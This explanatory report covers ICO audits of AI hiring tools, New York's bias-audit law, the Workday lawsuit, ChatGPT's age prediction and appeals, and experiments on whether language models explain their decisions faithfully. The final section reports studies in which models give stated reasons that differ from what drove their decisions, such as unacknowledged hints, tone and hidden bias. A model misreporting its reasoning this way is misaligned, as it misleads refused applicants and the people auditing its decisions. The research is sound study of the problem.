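From August 2023 to May 2024, ICO auditors read the policies and design documents of companies that supply AI recruitment tools and interviewed their staff, with the companies' agreement. Some of the tools scored written interview answers, but the audits did not cover generative AI, including chatbots that use it. The resulting report, *AI tools in recruitment* (ICO, 2024), does not give the number of companies audited, and the ICO's announcement (2024) refers only to "several".

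Most of the companies tested accuracy before launch and again later, by checking how closely the tool's output matched the results they expected. Each set its own minimum. Some kept only data points that correlated almost perfectly with the expected results, while others accepted a slight correlation. One company launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, relying on the tool being "at least better than random". The ICO was lenient because the tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could change. It added that relying on this standard would usually break data protection law if a tool made decisions by itself.

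How much a good test result means depends on what the company compared the tool's scores with. If it used recruiters' past choices, a high correlation shows that the tool imitates recruiters, including their mistakes. Later job performance would be a more informative comparison, but the company would have no performance data for the candidates it rejected, so it couldn't tell which of them would have done well.

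An employer could partly find out how many suitable candidates its tool screens out by interviewing some low scorers. If it interviewed 50 of them at random and wanted to hire ten, it would know that about one in five low scorers was someone it wanted to hire. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes an employer whose chat-based assessment gave each candidate a suitability score and a personality profile, marked green, amber or red. A red mark did not necessarily rule out an interview. But the employer did not track how often its reviewers offered a job to someone with a red mark, and the ICO found no evidence that it periodically checked the tool's decisions for accuracy or bias.

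### Gender and ethnicity guessed from a name

Several of the companies that the ICO audited in 2023 and 2024 had software that guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names alone. They usually did this to check whether their tools favoured some groups. But one company, which ran a database of profiles taken from job networking sites and data vendors, let recruiters use the guesses to filter suggested candidates by gender and ethnicity.

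When a company deliberately infers someone's characteristics, the ICO treats those inferences as special category data, even if they are guesses. Some companies had no lawful basis for making them, and candidates often did not know about them and could not access them. British courts do not have to follow the EU rulings that treat sensitive inferences the same way, so the regulator's position would be useful to an applicant with "possible depression" in her file.

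Wrong guesses can also hide the bias they are meant to reveal. Many vendors use the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. For example, a tool that selects 250 of 500 men (50%) and 150 of 500 women (30%) has a ratio of 0.6 and fails. If the company instead guesses gender from names and gets a random 30% of each group wrong, it labels 350 women and 150 men as women. The tool selected 180 of these 500 people (36%) and 220 of the 500 labeled as men (44%), so the ratio rises to 0.82 and the same tool passes. Real error rates for names may be much lower, but the companies that used guesses generally could not show that theirs were accurate enough.

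The ICO told companies to ask candidates directly instead of guessing, for example in an optional survey after the recruitment process. It said companies should delete any guesses they could find no lawful grounds for holding. Sapia.ai, which sells job interviews by text chat, reports in *ICO Recommendations for AI Tools in Recruitment* that it took part in this work. In late 2023 it stopped inferring special category data from the names of candidates who had not supplied that data.

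The auditors also found that some privacy policies mentioned AI only in very broad terms. One company that scored written interview answers referred candidates to the employers' policies for details, and those policies referred them back to the company. The ICO recommended that contracts state who has to inform candidates, and that companies write down how their staff should respond when a candidate challenges a score.

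The auditors made 296 recommendations in all. The companies accepted 97% of them fully and the rest partly, but it is less clear how many they carried out. The ICO's announcement describes the recommended actions as implemented. According to the audit report, however, the regulator followed up only with certain companies that still had significant problems, and found that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" its recommendations.

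### Employers who thought a person was deciding

The ICO then gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. They took part voluntarily, so they may be more careful than employers in general. The ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation.

The ICO's main finding was that many of these employers were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. They saw their software as support for hiring managers, who looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every score, but he read the applications marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO considered those rejections solely automated, even though a person had clicked the button.

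Large numbers of applications make it hard for employers to read every one. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that gets about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending five minutes on each would take one person more than 20 working weeks. In a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

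Two people who apply for the same job can therefore have different rights. The UK's rules on automated decisions, and the safeguards they require, apply if a manager only glances at a candidate's red score before rejecting her, but not if he weighs up her answers. Both candidates may get the same rejection email, so neither knows whether the rules apply to her. An employer that believes its managers are making the decisions also has no reason to set up the safeguards.

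The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* describes an employer that knew its hiring decisions were automated. It used a chatbot for first interviews, had AI score them, and let the score alone determine who got a face-to-face interview. Its emails gave candidates information about the decision and mentioned their right to human intervention, but the company had no method for handling such requests, so nobody would have considered a candidate's objection.

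Employers told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision. The ICO's evidence does not show why. Few people challenge a rejection by a human recruiter either, but the ICO also saw little sign that employers were telling candidates how their tools worked or how accurate they were. Without that information, candidates have little to base a challenge on.

The ICO does not count an automatic filter on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant may work in the UK, as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anything. That makes sense for most applicants, but someone who clicked "no" by mistake would have no right under these rules to have a person review the result.

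Sixteen employers have agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations, and the ICO's *Next steps* reports that the regulator has set employers a deadline to improve. The ICO also consulted on new guidance until 29 May 2026. In October it asked for evidence on AI agents, which will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its joint enforcement action in 2027.

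### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them audited for bias and to publish the results. The audits measure only whether a tool disadvantages groups defined by race or gender, as *Null Compliance* (2024) points out.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study in which researchers searched the websites of 267 employers with open jobs in the city, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices about automated tools. The missing documents do not prove that anyone broke the law, because an employer that uses no covered tool has nothing to publish. An outsider cannot tell such an employer from one that is hiding its use of one.

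In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. The audit judged the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DiNapoli's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

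Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list inconsistent handling of complaints and limited proactive enforcement among the causes. These faults reinforce each other. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often do not know that AI has screened them. Those who do not know are unlikely to complain, so a department that does few checks of its own will miss the employers that disclose least. The department has committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations.

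### Whether one applicant's score was wrong

These inspections provide good evidence that some vendors inferred ethnicity without a lawful basis, did little accuracy testing or told candidates almost nothing. They provide much less evidence about any particular score. The ICO's work with employers covered their processes rather than the outcomes for candidates, and the regulator did not fully explore the tools' accuracy.

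A published bias audit contains even less information about accuracy. A tool that gave every applicant a random score would be useless to the employer and unfair to everyone it rejected, but with enough applicants it would almost certainly pass the four-fifths rule, because it would select about the same share of each group.

In January and February 2026, Privacy International investigators created ten identical job advertisements and ten invented candidates with the same CV, then had each candidate apply for one of the jobs on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. On Talenteria, the scores differed enough that one candidate could get an interview while another was rejected. If identical candidates get opposite results for identical jobs, at least one result must be wrong, and the investigators could show this without knowing how good the candidate was.

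They also found that generic CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities. They tested CVs, not interview answers, but a vendor or employer could run the same experiment on a chat transcript.

Findings like these are useful to an applicant mainly as background. If the vendor never properly tested the tool that scored her, the employer cannot rely on the score as proof that she was unsuitable. But the score may still be right, and she would need her own transcript and ratings to argue that it was wrong.

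### Suing without being given a reason

US employers generally don't have to tell applicants why they were rejected. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold* are trying to get around this by arguing that hiring scores are consumer reports. Applicants can also sue under discrimination law without knowing why the software rejected them. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. If applicants show that the software disadvantages a protected group, the employer generally has to justify its use as job-related and necessary.

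*Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action filed in 2023, uses this theory against a vendor whose screening software many large employers use. Derek Mobley and three other plaintiffs allege that the software disadvantaged applicants because of race, age, disability or sex. Workday denies this. It told Reuters that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that its tools do not make hiring decisions (Reuters, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026).

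On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the latest version of the suit against Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe her reasoning in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin held that a vendor can be directly liable under California's discrimination law for what it does on an employer's behalf, although Workday had argued that its liability should depend on that of its customers. She also held that the law can apply to screening done from Workday's California headquarters, wherever the applicant lives.

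The part of the ruling most relevant to inferred traits concerns Jill Hughes's claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The plaintiffs allege that hiring software can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and screen people out because of "inferred health status". Lin allowed this claim to go ahead. A candidate could make the same claim if her chat interview had led a model to record "possible depression", and she would not have to show that the software used the word.

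In the ruling, Lin assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the court has not found that Workday's software discriminates or infers anyone's health. She rejected some of the case on procedural grounds. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either one.

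Many people whose scores are wrong also can't bring a discrimination claim. "Introvert" is not a protected characteristic, so a candidate who lost a job because of that label would have to show that it disadvantaged a protected group, such as people with a disability. To do that, she needs figures on how the software scored thousands of other applicants. The vendor and its customers hold those figures, and she can usually get them only through a lawsuit that survives the first motions to dismiss. Reuters reports that there have been few such suits, and that experts attribute this partly to their complexity and partly to applicants not knowing that an employer used AI.

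## ChatGPT's age prediction and its appeal route

OpenAI's software infers from how people use ChatGPT whether they are under 18. When it moves adults to the version for under-18s, OpenAI tells them and lets them prove their age. Rejected job applicants, by contrast, seldom learn what hiring software inferred about them. Being treated as a teenager by a chatbot is a much smaller loss than being refused a loan, but OpenAI has documented each step of the process, from the inference to the appeal.

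### How the system guesses an age

OpenAI set out its plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and began using the system on consumer accounts on 20 January 2026, with the EU due to follow within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the user is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics people talk about. OpenAI does not explain in these documents how much each signal counts.

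OpenAI automatically puts anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 into the teen version. Its age-prediction model can also overrule an adult date of birth, and OpenAI chooses the teen version whenever it is unsure. The model might classify a nurse as a teenager if she works nights and uses her own account to help her son with algebra. Some of these errors would occur however good the model was, because OpenAI treats "possibly under 18" as "under 18".

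Since 18 August 2026, flagged accounts have been moved to a separate version of ChatGPT, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reports that it covers free and paid personal plans worldwide, with full availability in Australia due on 8 September. The account stays active, but ChatGPT limits graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay and content about extreme dieting, and reminds the user to take breaks. According to an OpenAI manager quoted in Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings.

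The teen version can also infer that a user is taking a shortcut on homework and steer them towards Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer. If the nurse were studying for a professional exam, she might get these questions because ChatGPT had wrongly guessed both her age and her motives.

### How often it is wrong

The only public error rate for ChatGPT's age prediction comes from a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations for adults. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, and about 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week. Together these figures imply about 12 million misclassified minors a week, which is probably too high because some of the 100 million will have stated their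 real age and don't depend on the model. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the mode. OpenAI postponed it indefinitely in March 2026.

There appears to be no public figure for how often ChatGPT mistakes adults for minors, which is the error people appeal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints about this from "more than a few" adult subscribers, but the error rate can't be estimated from complaints.

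A hypothetical calculation shows why the missing figure matters. ChatGPT had a reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Suppose 150 million of them have accounts with an adult age, and 5% of these users (7.5 million) are really minors. If the model misses 12% of the minors, it catches 6.6 million. The number of adults it wrongly flags is 142.5 million multiplied by its unknown error rate for adults.

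| Adults wrongly flagged | Number of adults | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 million | 82% |
| 5% | 7.1 million | 48% |
| 10% | 14.3 million | 32% |

In the middle row, most of the people flagged are adults, although the model is right about roughly 95% of all accounts. This happens for the same reason as with the health flag for a rare trait. OpenAI can catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it would also flag more adults.

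Regulators mostly push in that direction. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors by October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In a case about the companion service Character.AI, Italy's data protection authority took the position that asking users their age is not enough, according to Mancino (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele*. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the added duties, which include assessing risks to minors and to fundamental rights, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

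Regulators disagree about whether guessing age from behaviour is acceptable. *Behavioural profiling for age assurance* (Shaffique and van der Hof, 2025) compares their positions. Britain's ICO accepts the method if it is proportionate and accurate and the company does not use the data for other purposes. Australia's online safety regulator sees it as a possible second check, for instance to find children who got past the first one. Spain's data protection authority considers profiling unnecessary for checking age. Shaffique and van der Hof side with the sceptics, partly because a platform has to monitor every user, adults included, to find the children.

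### Proof without an explanation

If a new prediction moves the nurse into the teen version, OpenAI emails her and shows her a prompt to verify her age. She can do this in her settings through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. If it confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting her age. Biometric Update, a trade publication, calls this an appeals process.

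The appeal route has some gaps. In January OpenAI promised that users wrongly classified as minors would always have a fast and simple way to restore full access. Its help page now says that verification is not available for every account, though adults reclassified by an updated prediction can use it at any time. Users who fail verification too many times have to contact support, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*. The appeal also corrects only the misclassification of adults as minors, because a 15-year-old whom the model classifies as an adult has little reason to complain.

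The nurse never learns whether her night shifts or the algebra caused the mistake. OpenAI's published answer to users who ask why their account moved is that predictions "can change over time". She can win her appeal without a better answer because the result makes clear what she has to prove. Her date of birth is a definite fact that a public authority recorded long before she opened an account. OpenAI's rule depends only on her age, so once she proves that she is over 18, the company has no grounds left for the restriction.

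A selfie is weaker evidence of age than an identity document. Persona can only estimate age from a face, so a selfie replaces a guess based on behaviour with one based on appearance. A 19-year-old who looks 16 could be judged under 18 both times and would then need an identity document.

Suppose a lender's system labels the nurse "unreliable" because she asked its assistant how to rearrange two missed appointments. No authority certifies reliability. She could send her payment history or a letter from her employer, but these show different things, so she needs the lender to explain what it means by the word before she can choose her evidence. Even if the lender accepted that evidence, it would still have to decide how much the label should count beside her debts and income, whereas OpenAI has nothing left to weigh once it accepts proof of a user's age.

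No document can disprove the label "depressed", just as none could disprove the loan applicant's "possible depression". A patient who sent her medical records to rebut the label would give the lender far more health data than it had before.

An applicant could still use proof to contest a fact behind a label, such as "no current contract", but the lender would have to name that fact first, and naming it would explain part of the decision.

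### What the appeal costs

Correcting one account does not correct the pattern behind the error. If the model tends to flag people who work nights, each has to prove their age separately, and nobody outside OpenAI can see what they have in common. Shaffique and van der Hof warn that assumptions about how people of a given age behave may disadvantage people with disabilities, neurodivergent people and users from other cultures. OpenAI says it uses what it learns to improve the model. It could also publish how many flagged adults later proved their age. That would give a minimum for the number of wrong flags, since some adults put up with the restrictions or leave.

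OpenAI has a fair reason to keep the weights of the signals secret, because teenagers could use them to pass as adults, but that reason does not apply to overall error rates.

The nurse also has to share more personal data to correct OpenAI's mistake. She gave OpenAI only her date of birth and her habits, but she now has to show her face or her passport to another company, Persona. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them, although it may receive a verified date of birth. When Persona matches a selfie to the photo on a document, it probably processes biometric data that the GDPR treats as special category data. She may have to hand over more sensitive information than OpenAI had inferred about her. If a third of the 7.1 million adults in the middle row of the table chose to verify, about 2.4 million people would show Persona their face or an identity document.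 One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar called the feature a "great way to force people to upload selfies".

OpenAI tells users who don't want their age predicted that they can verify it with Persona, if that option is available to them, and gives an email address for objections. Verifying turns off age prediction for the whole account, so if the nurse's son uses the account, he loses the protections too.

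Less intrusive proof is technically possible. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that would let a user show the platform she is over 18, with the help of a third party who knows her age, without revealing her name, face or date of birth. France's data protection authority has recommended this for age checks, and the EU's data protection authorities jointly recommend it where the risk to privacy is high. She would disclose less in order to appeal, but she would learn no more about the error.

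### Whether Article 22 applies

A model places the account under restrictions, and OpenAI describes no human involvement before they start. The decision would therefore be solely automated, and Article 22 would apply if the restrictions have an effect "similarly significant" to a legal one, as the refusal of a loan does.

For most adults it probably is not. They keep their account, can ask nearly anything they could before, and may be able to reverse the result in minutes. The argument is stronger for someone who cannot verify her age, perhaps because she has no identity document and keeps failing the selfie check. It is also stronger for a novelist who pays for ChatGPT to help with violent scenes and loses that help in the middle of a book.

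If Article 22 did apply, OpenAI would need one of its exceptions. The exception for contracts has a problem, because minors in many countries cannot make a valid contract, so a company that relies on one must already know the user's age. Shaffique and van der Hof identify this problem in the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing. OpenAI would also have to explain the result and let the user contest it before a person, so an automated check by Persona would not be enough.

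Without Article 22, she still has the right to correct inaccurate data, and age is especially well suited to correction. Shaffique and van der Hof object that people often can't use this right because they don't know a platform is estimating their age. That objection doesn't apply to adults moved to the teen version, because OpenAI notifies them by email.

### Account bans and reports to the police

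Some users lose their whole account, and whether proof of age can restore it depends on why they lost it. In Italy, where the law requires an age check, OpenAI has deactivated the accounts of users who missed the deadline to verify. They can restore their accounts by verifying through Stripe, a payments company. This doesn't change the account's age status, so an adult in the teen version has to verify again with Persona.

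Appealing a ban based on the content of chats differs from appealing an age prediction because the issue is what the user meant, which no document can prove. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that when users appear to be planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may report the user to the police. Its terms of use let people appeal a suspension by contacting support. A novelist banned over a threat she wrote for a villain would need to know which passage the reviewers had read so that she could show them the surrounding chapter. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give specific reasons when they suspend an account over its content, but it is unsettled whether private chatbot conversations count as hosted content.

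Article 22 probably does not apply to a ban unless the reviewers merely accept the software's flag, even though losing an account and its stored work is more serious than being moved to the teen version.

An appeal is least useful against a report to the police, because the harm may be done before the user learns of it. OpenAI did not say in its August announcement whether it tells users that it has reported them. It did say that it was not reporting cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Three weeks later, in its plan for age prediction, OpenAI made an exception for under-18s in acute distress, saying it might involve the police in rare cases, such as when it could not reach a parent. If OpenAI applied both policies as announced, it could call the police to an adult in crisis because it had wrongly guessed that she was under 18, and she could prove her age to them only after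 they arrived.

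## Experiments on whether language models can explain their decisions

US lenders must state the factors they actually considered, and EU companies must describe the procedure they actually applied. To comply, a company must be able to find this out. A lender that uses a scorecard can check the table of points. If it uses a language model, the easiest way is to ask the model why it recorded "unstable income", and the model will produce an answer. Researchers have tested how reliable such answers are.

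### Why a stated reason can differ from the real one

A language model labels a transcript through an enormous calculation and keeps no readable record of the steps. When the lender asks for a reason, the model generates new text that fits the transcript, the label and the question, but nothing forces that text to match the earlier calculation. Reasoning models come closer because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps can influence the answer. The steps can still omit other influences. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives two more reasons an explanation may be inaccurate: models tend to agree with users, and they sometimes invent details.

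Fluent self-criticism is not a reliable sign of a good explanation either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on judging the age of a text's author and explaining their answers after learning the truth. DeepSeek V4 produced the most self-critical explanations, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when it judged the texts independently.

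### Changing the input and running the model again

The most direct test treats an explanation as a claim about what would happen if the input were different. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, applied it to a task close to lending, matching clients with financial advisers. The researchers, who work at the bank BNY, wrote 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 facts such as age, goals and assets. A model chose one of 13 advisers for each client and named the three facts that had influenced it most. The researchers then gave the facts two scores:

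- **Necessity:** they swapped the fact for a very different value, left the rest alone, ran the model three times and recorded how often the choice changed.
- **Sufficiency:** they kept the fact, marked the other 17 as unknown, ran the model three times and recorded how often the choice stayed the same.

Across eight model settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, the order in which models listed their three facts only loosely matched the facts' measured influence, with an average correlation of about 0.35 on both scores. In about 58% of responses, some unnamed fact scored higher than the weakest of the three named ones. This comparison is harsh, because it sets the best of 15 unnamed facts against the worst of three, and scores based on three runs are coarse. The explanations were still informative, since the facts that models named most often over all the profiles were generally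 the ones that mattered most. Extra reasoning also helped. GPT-5.4 omitted a fact with a higher sufficiency score in 76% of responses without reasoning, and in 40% at the highest reasoning setting.

Some reasons refer to something missing, such as "no evidence of future work", so testing them requires adding text. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this on small open models that answered quiz questions about films and people. When a model ruled out a film because its profile lacked the director's date of death, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied one and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

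In the main run, adding the missing fact made the model switch to the rejected option more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two had this effect, it was the missing fact about three and a half times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or with six options instead of four. The control was needed because irrelevant sentences also changed some choices. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the fact described as missing was already in the profile. A lender whose model outputs "no evidence of future work" should therefore first check the transcript for such evidence.

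### A test on the applicant's chat

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it recorded "unstable income" because she wrote that she was between contracts. In an earlier invented example, the lender ran the model on the transcript with and without that remark. It could also run the model on three more versions of the transcript, and the results for these are invented here too.

| Version of the transcript | Runs with "unstable income" |
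|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 of 20 |
| "Between contracts" deleted | 15 of 20 |
| A remark about the weather deleted | 16 of 20 |
| Only "between contracts" kept, the rest replaced with neutral text | 6 of 20 |
| The same facts in formal, correct English | 7 of 20 |

Deleting the remark the lender cited makes hardly more difference to the label than deleting one about the weather, so the remark was not necessary for the label. Keeping only that remark usually fails to produce the label, so it was not sufficient either. Rewriting the chat in formal English, with the same facts, removes the label most of the time. On these figures, the lender's explanation is unfaithful, and the applicant's casual style affected the label more than her contracts did.

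The repeated runs matter because identical inputs can produce different outputs and explanations, as *From Plausible to Actionable* stresses. A share p measured over n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a share near one half and 20 runs, that is about 0.11, or roughly two runs. Chance could therefore explain the gap between 15 and 16, but the gap between 18 and 7 is too large for that. Someone should also check that the formal version contains the same facts, since a rewrite can turn "might have mixed up a date" into a firm statement.

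The whole test takes 100 short runs, but the applicant cannot perform it herself, because she has neither the lender's model nor its instructions.

### Predicting the next decision from the explanation

A faithful explanation should also help a reader guess what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement. A model decides a case and explains its answer. The researchers pick a second case that differs in at most two facts. Other models predict the first model's answer to the second case, once without seeing its explanation and once with it. The researchers then compare both predictions with what the first model actually does:

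gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%.

The gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. One task was to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about how a model decides.

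Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models guessed wrong. For the larger models, the rate was about 6% to 9%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. If the larger models' rate carried over to refusal letters, 60 to 90 in every 1,000 would mislead their recipients, who could not tell whether their own letter was one of them.

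In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to explain how they use the most relevant facts. This is a concern for lenders, because their notices are supposed to cover those facts.

### Planting a cue

In the tests above, researchers have to work out what influenced the model. They can avoid this by planting an influence themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

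Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young reports that a similar test in 2025 found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The best newer models clearly exceed those rates, but small differences mean little because Young found that three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart.

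The gap between a model's reasoning and the answer it shows the user is larger. A keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them only the reasoning mentioned the hint, and in 11.8% neither text did. A lender that drafts its letters from the visible answer would therefore miss much of what the reasoning contains, so it would do better to save the reasoning too, if its supplier provides it.

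These experiments used exam questions with artificial hints, while a real chat contains many faint influences instead of one obvious one. A lender could still adapt the method by adding "branch manager's first impression: weak" to a sample of old files, counting the extra refusals and checking how many of the refusal letters mention the manager.

### Language models that approve loans and screen candidates

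Lenders have some reason to try using language models to make decisions. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model predicted the outcomes of personal loans about as well as conventional machine learning models, and did better when the prompt included a conventional model's prediction. The loans came from the US platform LendingClub, which has published loan records, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Still, the result suggests that language models' accuracy is less of a problem than the reasons they give for their decisions.

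Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influence models' decisions but that the models do not mention in their reasoning, in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had seven models decide on up to 2,500 invented loan applications, 1,336 CVs and 1,500 university applications. Software suggested attributes that might matter, such as tone or gender, and wrote two versions of each application that differed in only one attribute. The researchers counted an attribute as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions significantly and the model's reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

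Wording was one of these influences. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models approved 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more loan applications when the text was formal instead of casual. Those two and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved between 2.1 and 4.8 points more when the English was good. One applicant, with an income of $197,930 and a credit score of 743, asked for $73,937 to pay for a holiday. The larger Gemma model refused the casual version of the application, calling the holiday "a significant red flag", but approved the formal version and rated the risk "very low". When tone changed this model's decision, its reasoning cited tone only 2.4% of the time. A refusal letter that cited the holiday would name a real feature of the application but leave out the tone that changed the decision.

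The effects are small, and the study's models date from 2025. The blank results for tone in the other five models are hard to interpret because the software did not propose every attribute for every model. When the researchers repeated the loan test five times on the smaller Gemma model, the preference for good English appeared in four runs and never reversed. The researchers tested grammatical errors but not dialect, though the same method would work for dialect. Style probably matters more for chat data than for application forms, because people write more casually to a chatbot.

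Models can also react to how the lender words its question. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), language models approved or refused invented loans and rated their risk. Two Gemma models responded mainly to differences between applicants. Other models also reacted to framing and wording, or gave answers that varied when the applicant had not changed. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Gemma models of the same sizes were sensitive to tone, so a model that is little affected by how the lender asks can apparently still react to how the applicant writes.

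In hiring experiments, the results depend on how realistic the test is. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that four models showed little bias by race or gender with a simple prompt, but favoured Black and female candidates once the prompt described a real company. A vendor could therefore sell a biased tool that had passed the vendor's own simplified test. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports bias in the same direction across 29 models, along with a penalty for disabled candidates. That penalty is more worrying for someone whose file contains "possible depression", since she could lose a job because of the label and receive a letter that gives her experience as the reason.

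### A true reason that leaves the applicant refused

An accurate explanation can still fail the person who acts on it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied refusals made by fixed rules so that he could calculate the true reasons exactly. He used language models only to write the explanations. Four of his seven rule systems control access to software or documents. The other three are simplified versions of the US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid.

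In one case, a family applies for public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, correctly explained that the assets were too high. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, the house would still disqualify it.

Arunkumar counts an explanation as giving recourse if some change to the facts it cites would get the same request approved. He shows that a single correct reason meets this test only if it shares a fact with every other reason for the refusal. In six of the seven systems, no single reason was enough in 95% to 100% of the refusals that had two or more reasons.

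He then scored 141,750 explanations by 20 models. The five strongest were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5. With the ordinary instruction to write two to four sentences, the share of explanations that gave recourse fell as the number of reasons rose.

| Reasons for refusal | 11 small open models | 5 strongest models | Facts that must change, on average |
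|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 84% | 4.5 |

The last row points to a problem with US adverse action notices, because the CFPB doubts that giving more than four reasons would help an applicant. A lender could list four true reasons and still leave out the one that would get her next application denied.

Three language models judged whether the reasons stated in a sample of explanations were true. They gave high marks for correctness to between 84% and 89% of the explanations, but those marks barely distinguished the explanations that gave recourse from the rest. When Arunkumar asked GPT-6 Luna whether acting on an explanation would work, its ratings separated the two groups almost perfectly.

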